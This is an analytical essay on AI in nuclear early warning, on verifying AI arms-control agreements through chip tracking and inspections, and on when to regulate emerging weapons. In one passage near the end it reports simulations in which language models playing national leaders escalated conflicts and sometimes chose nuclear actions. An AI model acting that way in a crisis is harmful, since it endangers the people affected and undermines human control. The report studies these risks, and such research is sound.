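In September 1983, a satellite system falsely reported five American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. He decided that the report was an error, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radars showed nothing. He could do this because he had separate pieces of evidence to compare.

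AI could undermine the protection American commanders get from checking two kinds of sensor: satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that detect the missile itself. If each gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and their faults were unrelated, both would do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. But if one AI program processes both sets of data, a single fault could produce both alarms. The second sensor would then add much less protection than it appears to.

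People under stress also tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Kimball (2026) worries in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that commanders will receive menus of options generated by an algorithm and overlook anything not listed, such as waiting or calling the other side. Slovic and Lin (2026) add in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Shanahan warns of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The phrase suggests a commander whose only remaining view of the situation is the one the system provides.

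#### Why governments will not simply keep AI out

AI might also make a false alarm less likely. It could detect that a supposed missile is moving like a satellite, or find a faulty sensor before anyone relies on it. Faster analysis could give a president ten minutes to think instead of five. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, the speaker in favour of more AI argued that it suits nearly every part of nuclear command and control except automated release of the weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* likewise accepts human control of launches but recommends using AI to understand how a conflict might escalate.

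Kimball and his critics disagree less about the benefits than about whether armed forces will use them in the right way. A president could use five extra minutes to check the evidence, or planners could use them to demand a faster response. Shanahan sees both benefits and risks, but on balance fears what would happen if AI greatly shortened the time for a nuclear decision or reduced meaningful human involvement.

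A rule for warning and advice therefore has to separate good uses from bad ones, and the difference may lie in how an officer uses the information on a screen. Such a rule is much harder to write than "no machine may launch a missile".

### Turning the pledge into something checkable

For a non-binding commitment to change what states do, governments would first have to agree on what it means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that they share no definition of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop", and that this holds back common standards. Usually a human "in" the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a human "on" the loop supervises and can stop it. If there are only a few minutes to respond to a possible attack, a human "on" the loop could have very little control.

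Shanahan called the principle endorsed by Biden and Xi an "important starting point" and hoped Trump and Xi would begin turning it into concrete measures. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that agreements must turn the principle into operational safeguards.

Kimball wants "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop a system from moving towards nuclear use without human approval. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for ways AI could cause an accident. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that American defence and nuclear agencies write a standard method for assessing the risks, with stricter oversight where a failure could cause escalation.

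These safeguards could all make an accident less likely, but a rival would be able to see some of them much better than others.

| Safeguard | Proposed by | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| A published policy on human control | UN General Assembly | Whether the policy exists, and whether it later changes |
| Physical separation between early-warning AI and launch systems | Kimball | Very little without access, though a government could demonstrate the design on a copy |
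| No AI in choosing nuclear targets | Kimball | Almost nothing |
| Regular reports to an international group of experts | Kimball | Whether reports arrive, and whether they fit other intelligence |
| Independent audits | Kimball | The auditors' conclusions, if rivals trust the auditors |
| National fail-safe reviews | Nuclear Threat Initiative | That a review took place, and any summary the government releases |
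| A standard risk assessment | Federation of American Scientists | The method, if published, but not the classified results |

The most useful safeguards are often the hardest to check. Physical separation would improve safety more than a published policy would, but a rival would have to take it largely on trust. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may have no way to verify that humans control each other's weapons.

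States could accept that the safeguards mainly protect the country that adopts them. The United States would benefit from finding a fault in its own warning software whether or not China checked its own, so it can start without a deal. Alternatively, states could add steps that a rival can observe, even if those steps cover only part of the problem.

For example, the United States and China could replace the 2024 sentence with a short list of commitments:

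1. By an agreed date, each publishes a rule that no AI assessment of an attack may reach its leader until officers have checked the original data from two kinds of sensor.
2. Each keeps the software that processes one sensor's data separate from the software for the other.
3. Each reports every year how many times it has tested this procedure, and describes at least one failure and how it fixed it.
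4. The two test their AI incident channel twice a year without warning, and each has to answer within an hour.

A rival could easily tell whether the rule had been published and whether anyone had answered the channel. It could judge whether the annual report was plausible, but not whether it was complete, and it would have to take the separation of the software on trust. This is much weaker verification than New START's, but rivals could see if a government broke its promise by ignoring the channel or stopping its reports, which they cannot do under the present commitment.

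Publishing how officers confirm an attack could help an enemy fool them, so the published rule would have to leave out details such as which sensors count and how long the check takes. Reports could also become a formality, with each side describing one harmless failure a year.

Kimball would go beyond the software and have nuclear powers give up plans that depend on firing back promptly. This is probably the most effective idea, because a leader who can wait a day has time to find out that an alarm was false, whatever caused it. It would also be one of the hardest to negotiate, since countries that keep missiles in fixed silos worry about losing them if they wait.

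### Do promises lead to treaties?

Supporters of shaping how the technologies develop can reply that it is too soon to judge. Norms spread slowly, and the oldest of these pledges dates only from 2022. A pledge that changes little at first may still help bring about a treaty later.

Countries have turned a non-binding commitment about weapons in space into a treaty rule before. In September 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States each indicated that they were willing not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. In October the General Assembly welcomed this and called on every other country to do the same, but neither the statements nor the resolution was binding. Just over three years later, governments put the rule into the Outer Space Treaty in nearly the same words. No country is known to have broken it, though the Soviet Union came close with a missile designed to enter orbit and come down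 before completing a full circle.

Autonomous weapons provide the most obvious evidence that non-binding commitments don't change what states do. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Seven years later they could agree only to two more years of talks, on a text that may not be binding. The principles may even have helped opponents of a treaty, who could cite them to argue that governments were already dealing with the problem.

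In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had both promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither wanted to very much, since a missile on the ground was cheaper and more accurate. A short binding treaty against letting machines decide on a launch is plausible for similar reasons. The United States, Russia and China all say that humans will decide, and none of them seems to want anything else. The anti-satellite pledge is further from becoming a binding treaty because Russia and China have rejected it.

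Rules for AI in warning and advice look more like rules for autonomous weapons, because armed forces already use these systems, see benefits in them, and have not agreed on what the main terms mean. A treaty on machine launch could make those rules harder to agree on if governments treated it as proof that they had solved the whole problem.

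## Whether limits on AI can be verified

Rivals would find it hard to trust an agreement limiting AI unless each could check what the other's computers were doing. But these checks could expose military plans and valuable software that may be on the same computers. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such conflicts between verification and secrecy are the main obstacle to arms control in general.

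Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually both gain by agreeing on the outcome in advance and saving the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. But a country could prove it was complying by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman think it refuses because those inspectors would also learn how to attack it.

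### How much inspectors can see

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country could arm in secret and the other tries to catch it. A deal lasts only if inspections are good enough to make cheating a bad bet. If we ignore the cost of the weapons and any preference for gains now over gains later, the condition is:

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *R* ≥ *p* × *G*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given month, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the reward for complying, which a country loses if it is caught cheating, and *G* is the gain from having the new weapons. A country whose programme succeeds also loses the reward, because it reveals the weapons in order to bargain with them.

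Suppose the reward is worth 10, the weapons are worth 50, and a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding each month. Cheating then has an expected gain of 5, so inspectors need at least a 44% chance of detecting it each month. If the programme has a 15% chance of succeeding, inspectors need about a 71% chance of detecting it.

Closer inspection also reveals more about a country's defences. Beyond some point, the inspecting country would rather break the deal and use what it has learned, either to attack or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses. Suppose this happens once inspections can detect 60% of cheating. If the chance of secret success is 10%, inspections that detect between 44% and 60% of cheating would work, but if the chance is 15%, no level of inspection would. So a technology that lets countries cheat faster can rule out an agreement that both governments want.

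The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, some deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat.

Inspections in Iraq failed to settle whether the country still had banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to enter palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion in 2003.

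The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could be verified without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could watch the construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of weapons had fallen.

In the INF talks, the United States first called for inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed monitoring a single missile plant with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections, partly because they decided their generals were hiding incompetence more than military secrets.

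How much a country can safely reveal is therefore partly a political judgement, and the model does not predict when a government will revise that judgement. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can create enough uncertainty that rivals take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive checks.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the same reasoning to 24 military technologies, and rate each on two scales.

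Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could turn a civilian version into a weapon. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors who look closely will see many things unrelated to the treaty.

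| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military versions are easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970; satellites before 1970 | Warships, military aircraft, tanks |
| **Military versions are hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material; hypersonic vehicles | Cyber weapons; recent drones; modern biotechnology; satellites since 1970 |

Governments have found ways to limit warships without inspections and to limit nuclear material with very intrusive inspections. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so the country can let them in. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

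Technologies can move between these groups. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. American officials wanted inspections, which Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites, and the two countries limited missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for this agreement, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the changes in the rockets.

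Satellites became harder to control. During talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly sought limits on the Space Shuttle. They feared it could attack satellites, while the United States considered it a civilian spacecraft. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that trying to verify one would require inspections that revealed too much.

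Cyber tools have both problems. The same code may help a company test its own network or help an army break into someone else's, and it runs on computers that hold other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Inspectors would have to examine the software itself to find out what a military model was for, and giving them that access could expose how a government's other weapons and products work.

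This is a forecast, though, because Vaynman and Volpe's 24 cases exclude technologies that only support or improve weapons, as well as the means of producing them. Microprocessors, for example, did not count. Excluding the means of production matters because nuclear inspectors spend most of their time on it, checking the plants that could make material for a bomb, which is easier than searching a whole country for bombs.

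### Counting chips instead of models

Inspectors might be able to count the chips that train AI models, although Dodge and Hochberg (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026) are right that nobody can usefully count the models themselves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds several proposals that treat advanced chips much as nuclear agreements treat uranium and plutonium.

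The comparison makes some sense, because the largest training runs take months and a great deal of electricity, and few companies can make the chips. Hatz also records many objections to it. For verification, the most serious difference is probably that physics sets a fairly stable minimum for the plutonium in a bomb, while AI developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing.

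A system for monitoring training compute would have four main steps:

1. Each government lists its AI chips, and inspectors track new ones from the factory.
2. Inspectors visit data centres to confirm that the chips are where the list puts them.
3. The data centres keep tamper-evident records of what the chips do. One way to make such a record is to give each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain.
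4. Inspectors add up the declared work and check whether enough chip time is missing to hide a forbidden training run.

Suppose a treaty requires governments to declare any training run above 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours on chips that perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's widely used H100 achieves in training. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records account for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are far too few for a secret run above the threshold, although inspectors would also have to add up unaccounted hours from other data centres and other months.

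The arithmetic is useful only if the records are accurate. Inspectors could check them by repeating part of a declared job on computers that both countries trust and comparing the results. But nobody has yet built a data centre that the United States and China would both trust with their most valuable software.

### Six ways to check what chips are doing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing is what it claims, and that the country has no undeclared computing. Undeclared computing could include unexplained work in a known data centre, a hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered across many sites.

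They propose six layers of checks. Each layer, if complete, could show on its own whether a country was complying, and using several would help cover the weaknesses of any one.

| Layer | How it would work | What exists and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but they need much stronger protection against a hostile state |
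| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips; the devices and the software to interpret the data need development |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure things such as power use, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing data centres; they still need suitable sensors, trusted computers and better ways to spot faked work |
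| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations, with protection and rewards | Governments could start these soon, but a small and loyal team might keep its secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Governments have done this before, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations look for violations | Already in use, but it is hard to share the evidence or know what it missed |

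The half of these layers that depends on people is therefore more or less available now. Baker and colleagues think that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. One difficulty is that states would have to trust whoever makes the chips and sensors. China might reasonably worry that an American-designed chip was sending Washington more information than the treaty allowed, and checking chips for hidden back doors at large scale is an unsolved problem.

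Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and their combined chance of catching a violation depends on this. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. But a government that gave a secret project to a few carefully chosen people would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews at once, and the real figure could then be much closer to 50%.

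### What inspectors can do without new technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more optimistic about acting soon. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they argue that letting people into data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

A chip could prove its rough location by answering messages from servers around the world, since a quick reply means the chip can't be far from the server. But the chip would have to sign its replies with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Inspectors can avoid this problem by going to the data centre, counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure none leave. They could start doing this immediately.

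Inspectors could also check the cables connecting a data centre's chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions send out relatively little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The data centre could still answer questions efficiently but would be poor at large training runs. The approach is attractive because inspectors would not need to see any code, although they would need regular access to the building.

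Physical inspection reduces the need for new engineering, but it requires governments to reveal more. A government might let foreign inspectors into a commercial data centre but not into one that its intelligence agencies use, and a treaty that exempted the second would be easy to evade. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their approach requires a lot of political will, and that most of the technical methods they examine still need years of research.

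Verification would focus on tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring, since a few such sites could train one model together.

This would be a huge job. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a family of AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. They had as much computing power as 2 million H100s, so a country that diverted 0.5% of them would have the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Watching only the famous companies would not be enough, because Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

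### A deal to declare large training runs

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement more modest than a limit. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set number of computing operations and let the other monitor it. Neither country could carry out such a run in secret, but the agreement would not cap the size of their models.

National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrow reports drawn from these records, compare the reports with lists of chips, and request a visit if it found a discrepancy.

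An agreement would give each country some warning of what the other was building, so it could avoid expensive emergency programmes based on rumours. The deal is worthwhile to both only if neither expects a short lead to become permanent. If a three-month lead could give a country a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI, the leader would have little reason to give its rival any warning. Daley assumes that the two governments have enough shared interest to make a deal, but does not try to prove it.

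Daley, who is chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, gives three warnings from the history of arms control:

1. **The evidence and the secrets come from the same place.** Records of how a data centre uses its chips could show whether it broke the agreement, but they could also show how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work.
2. **Better monitoring can also mean better spying.** An analyst could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to work out a company's schedule. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with more capable AI.
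3. **Politicians decide how much verification is enough.** In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came directly from the science. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections.

These problems make each other worse. Suppose China shares less data because it fears what American analysts might learn from it. Americans become less certain that China is complying, and senators who dislike the agreement demand more access. China sees the demand as evidence that the Americans want to spy, and offers even less. Better software for analysing the data could increase both American confidence that China is complying and Chinese fear of what the data might reveal.

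This complicates Coe and Vaynman's hope that better sensors would make arms control easier. Sensors help when they let a country check on its rival from outside, as satellites did with missile silos, but they may not help when they depend on the rival's cooperation and reveal more than it intended.

Daley thinks that monitoring systems need "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected country check what the system collected and kept. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that some agreement would be possible if engineers achieved this completely. The INF sensor did something similar for missiles, but a missile leaving a factory is much simpler than a data centre. Daley calls it conjecture that anyone could achieve filterability for AI against a determined state.

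Scientists could test whether limits on AI can be verified before governments start negotiating. An international group of experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants AI companies, chipmakers and independent scientists to run similar tests in much shorter cycles. They would measure what each verification system detects, what information it leaks and how long it takes. Speed is especially important because inspectors who discover a training run after the developer has finished and copied the model are too late to warn anyone.

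### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

A treaty based on training compute needs a threshold, and 10^26 operations is a natural one to consider. A developer would reach it in about 29 days with 100,000 of the chips described above, or in about 289 days with 10,000. The longer run would give inspectors a good chance of noticing it.

But developers keep learning to do more with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that AI algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, the computing needed to match today's 10^26-operation model will fall quickly.

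| When | Operations needed for the same capability | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 29 days | 289 days |
| One year later | 1.7×10^25 | 5 days | 48 days |
| Two years later | 2.8×10^24 | 19 hours | 8 days |

After one year, a developer could train the same model with a sixth of the operations, so it would no longer have to declare the run. After two years, the 100,000-chip developer could finish the run in less than the 32 hours' notice that New START required before an inspection team arrived. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a secret programme has a better chance of succeeding each month, so inspectors need to detect more.

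Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a country that secretly diverted the same small share of new chips each year would get 2.5 times as much computing power from them as it did the year before. If algorithms also became six times better over that year, the newly diverted chips could do about 15 times as much.

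These figures probably overstate how easy it would be to cheat. The sixfold estimate is an average, and a country that is behind may not know the leader's best methods. It would also be matching an old model while the leader trained a better one. If the treaty is meant to warn that a rival is pulling ahead, inspectors can concentrate on the largest training runs and let the threshold rise with them. But if it is meant to stop anyone from building a model that could, say, help design a biological weapon, last year's capability remains dangerous and the threshold has to fall.

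#### Making the threshold adjustable

The simplest answer is to divide the threshold by six every year. After two years, it would be 2.8×10^24 operations, which 1,000 chips could perform in about 80 days. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller clusters, including many that belong to universities and ordinary companies. At some point the treaty's burdens would outweigh its benefits, or people would stop cooperating with it.

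A better version would let experts revise the threshold as they learned more. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 13 months to agree to add the Novichok nerve agents to its lists, which was quick for a treaty. If the efficiency of AI training grew sixfold a year, it would grow about sevenfold in that time. A treaty on AI could instead lower the threshold automatically by about 36% every three months, or sixfold over a year, unless both sides agreed on another figure.

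However, experts would need to know how efficient the best developers had become in order to choose the right threshold. This is among the things companies most want to keep secret, and a government would worry about revealing it to a rival. If the experts relied on outsiders' guesses, they could easily set the threshold too high or too low. The conflict between openness and security therefore also affects the choice of threshold.

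Governments could use compute to decide which models to test, and use the test results to decide which models to restrict. A run above a fairly low threshold would trigger tests for dangerous abilities, and the developer could continue if the model passed. This deals better with efficiency gains, because a model that needed less compute would still have to pass the same tests if it was above the threshold. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing AI is still at an early stage. Inspectors would also need to check that the developer was showing them the right model.

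Daley notes that some reasoning models gain new abilities when they use more computing to work on a question, so a country could make a model more capable without another large training run. Monitoring training would miss this, so inspectors would also have to look at how data centres run models.

### Why this would not verify limits on military use

Even a perfect system for monitoring training would reveal little about how armed forces use AI. Suppose China declared a training run and American inspectors confirmed its size. They would know roughly how large the new model was, but not whether an officer was later using it to choose targets. Running a finished model usually takes far fewer chips than training it, and an army can copy the model to a server inside a base that no inspector may enter.

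The methods of Baker and colleagues apply to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. They could help check some rules on military AI if a country did that much computing where inspectors could monitor it. Many military systems would be too small for these methods. Others could be in command posts, where a government has the strongest reasons to refuse access.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare verifying limits on AI with a problem under the INF Treaty. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which it allowed. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz think that AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers are examining the internal workings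 of models, but their methods do not yet give answers that experts would generally accept.

Simulations can reveal some dangers. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated conflicts to some extent, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A later experiment found catastrophic behaviour in simulations with 12 newer models. Two governments could agree to run such tests on their military models. But a good result would not prove that a model behaves the same way in a real crisis, and an army could pass the test with one model and then deploy another.

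A treaty could avoid some of these problems by limiting what armed forces do instead of what they own. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this for technologies in the dead zone. If two countries promised not to attack each other's nuclear command networks, for example, neither would have to inspect the other's software. The victim might notice an attack, though it could struggle to identify the attacker. But governments can respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a disrupted satellite but not for a mistaken nuclear launch. This approach also works much less well for promises to keep humans in control, because a country can rarely see whether its rival is keeping such a promise.

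CNAS thinks a ban on all military uses of AI is not feasible because the technology is too widely available. That leaves narrower rules, most of which governments would have to check through exchanges of information, demonstrations and ordinary intelligence. Monitoring the training of AI models could still help a little, since defence contractors increasingly build on models from commercial companies. A declared training run might give a rival several months' notice of abilities that could later reach the armed forces, even if the rival could not tell when they had done so.

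## Whether to set rules before or after a technology matures

A limit on training compute can go out of date within a year, which may be a reason for governments to wait until AI matures before they write rules for it. Jenkins presents the choice of when to act as a dilemma. States that agree on rules too quickly may get "locked in" to an approach that misjudges how a technology will develop and how armed forces will use it, but if they wait too long, they may lose the chance to influence either.

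David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, governments can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), which cites Collingridge, adds that there is a mismatch between those who have the power to govern AI and those who have an interest in doing so.

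Collingridge worried that technologies become hard to change. Jenkins's version adds that agreements do too, so a treaty could end up enforcing a mistake.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) presents the atomic bomb as a cautionary tale of how states adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot give it up. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, and forty years later the world had about 70,000 warheads. But the bomb is an awkward example of the danger of delay, because governments did try to control it early. The United States proposed international control in 1946, when no other country had the bomb, but the talks failed.

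### Why states wait

One explanation for why states wait to set rules is that they cannot foresee a technology's harms. Justin Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this is incomplete. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019), a working paper last revised in May 2026, sets out a theory in which the leading country keeps its work secret so that rivals cannot copy it. Because its rivals are secretive too, it cannot tell how close behind they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Canfil returned to the question in *The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies* (2026).

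Suppose a country gains 10 points a year while it alone has a new weapon, and loses 6 a year once its rival has one too, because it then has to pay for an arms race. Over ten years, an eight-year lead would gain it 68 points, while a two-year lead would lose it 28. If a ban is worth zero points, it looks attractive only if the country expects its lead to last less than about three years and nine months. If the country thinks an eight-year lead is twice as likely as a two-year one, it expects to gain 36 points by going ahead. If the rival then catches up after two years, the country will wish it had asked for a ban, but by then both sides will have weapons to give up.

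The theory therefore predicts that only unusually far-sighted leaders who suspect their lead will be short will favor early limits. Canfil tests the theory with original data on anticipatory agreements since 1850 and two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea.

The United States seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972 to wash out enemy supply routes. It later gave up weather weapons and joined a 1977 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification. Canfil (2024) writes that the United States gave up the weapons because the technology might be a "Pandora's box" that could fall into the wrong hands, not because they were impossible. This fits the theory well, since a rival with aircraft and the right chemicals could also seed clouds.

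Low military value might explain both cases about as well, though. Rainmaking did not win the Vietnam War for the United States. Submarines could already hide nuclear missiles at sea, so members of the 1971 treaty that banned nuclear weapons on the ocean floor gave up little. It is hard to tell whether a government agrees to a ban because it fears losing its lead or because it doesn't much want the weapon.

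On AI, the theory suggests that American interest in limits will depend on how far behind officials think China is. Dodge and Hochberg's estimate that the American advantage has a half-life of five to ten years is a reason to wait. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the doctrine that follows from such confidence, which is to put off rules until a country has an "unassailable lead". The doctrine works only if three things are true:

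- The lead lasts.
- Rules would slow development enough to matter.
- Getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Canfil's theory casts doubt on the first, because secrecy can make a short lead look long. Better information about rivals would help, which also supports Daley's proposal that the United States and China declare large training runs to each other. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, now runs a "Science and Technology Watchtower" to spot developments that matter for disarmament. It can follow published research, but it will probably miss the secret programmes that matter most in Canfil's account.

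There are also reasons to wait besides trying to win. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), which discusses American AI bills, argues that governments often do better to see where problems arise than to rush to close the gap between law and technology. Waiting might also produce better ways to verify an agreement. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026) draws on a workshop that explored how new technologies could help verify arms control agreements.

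Rinehart's argument is stronger for domestic law than for arms treaties. A parliament that waits a year can still pass its bill, but a treaty needs the consent of the countries it would restrict, and they may be less willing to agree once they have bought the weapon and trained with it.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. According to an article published by the ICRC (2019), states rejected the idea for almost a decade because they thought such weapons belonged to "science fiction". But armies were already using other lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

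They changed their minds for two reasons. First, campaigners made the injury easier to imagine. An ICRC pamphlet in 1994 compared the lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918, and Human Rights Watch campaigned in the United States. Second, the weapons were no longer hypothetical, because by early 1995 manufacturers were advertising two types of laser that could blind soldiers, including a Chinese one, the ZM-87. The United States cancelled its own programme shortly before the final negotiations.

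In October 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss that leaves vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. (Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200.) States may not use these weapons or transfer them to anyone.

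The protocol left a lot legal:

- lasers that measure distance or guide weapons
- lasers that dazzle people temporarily
- lasers that damage cameras and other sensors
- accidental blinding by a laser with another legitimate purpose
- developing and producing blinding lasers, which the protocol does not mention

It took effect in 1998, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counts 110 parties as of July 2024. CNAS says the ban has worked remarkably well.

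Armies could give up blinding lasers because they kept nearly all the benefits of laser technology. A soldier who can aim a beam at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead, and smoke or protective goggles can weaken the beam. Each army also had to worry about its own soldiers and pilots being blinded. Campaigners had an unusually strong case because the weapon was horrifying and armies lost little by giving it up.

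Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies often want the very function that campaigners want to restrict. If jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, software that can choose a target lets the drone carry on. An army would lose much more by giving up this ability than it lost by giving up blinding lasers.

The laser ban is also a less clear example of acting early than it seems. Governments agreed to it before anyone had used the weapons in battle, but only after nine years of campaigning, when companies were already trying to sell them. The best time to set rules may be when a weapon is close enough to seem real but armies do not yet depend on it. That period can be short, so governments need to have a draft and a forum ready in advance.

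### The ban on dropping bombs from balloons

In 1899 countries meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Bombing from balloons was inaccurate then, so most countries gave up little. They set a time limit because they expected someone to build a balloon that could be steered and aimed. Britain refused to ratify the ban.

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and the ban lapsed in 1905. When countries met again in 1907, France, Germany and Italy opposed a renewal, largely because each was making progress in aviation. Britain switched to supporting the ban because it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

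The ban also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which arguably included aeroplanes, so the negotiators had foreseen the technology reasonably well. The ban failed because it expired just as bombing from the air was becoming useful, and the countries that expected to be good at it did not want to renew it.

The 1907 conference prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase delegates chose to include attacks from the air. States returned to the subject in 1923, but no government formally adopted the resulting rules. States agreed on binding rules for air attacks on land targets in 1977, 70 years after the conference, and bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the meantime. Supporters of early rules can still argue that the 1907 conference started the process that led to the binding rules.

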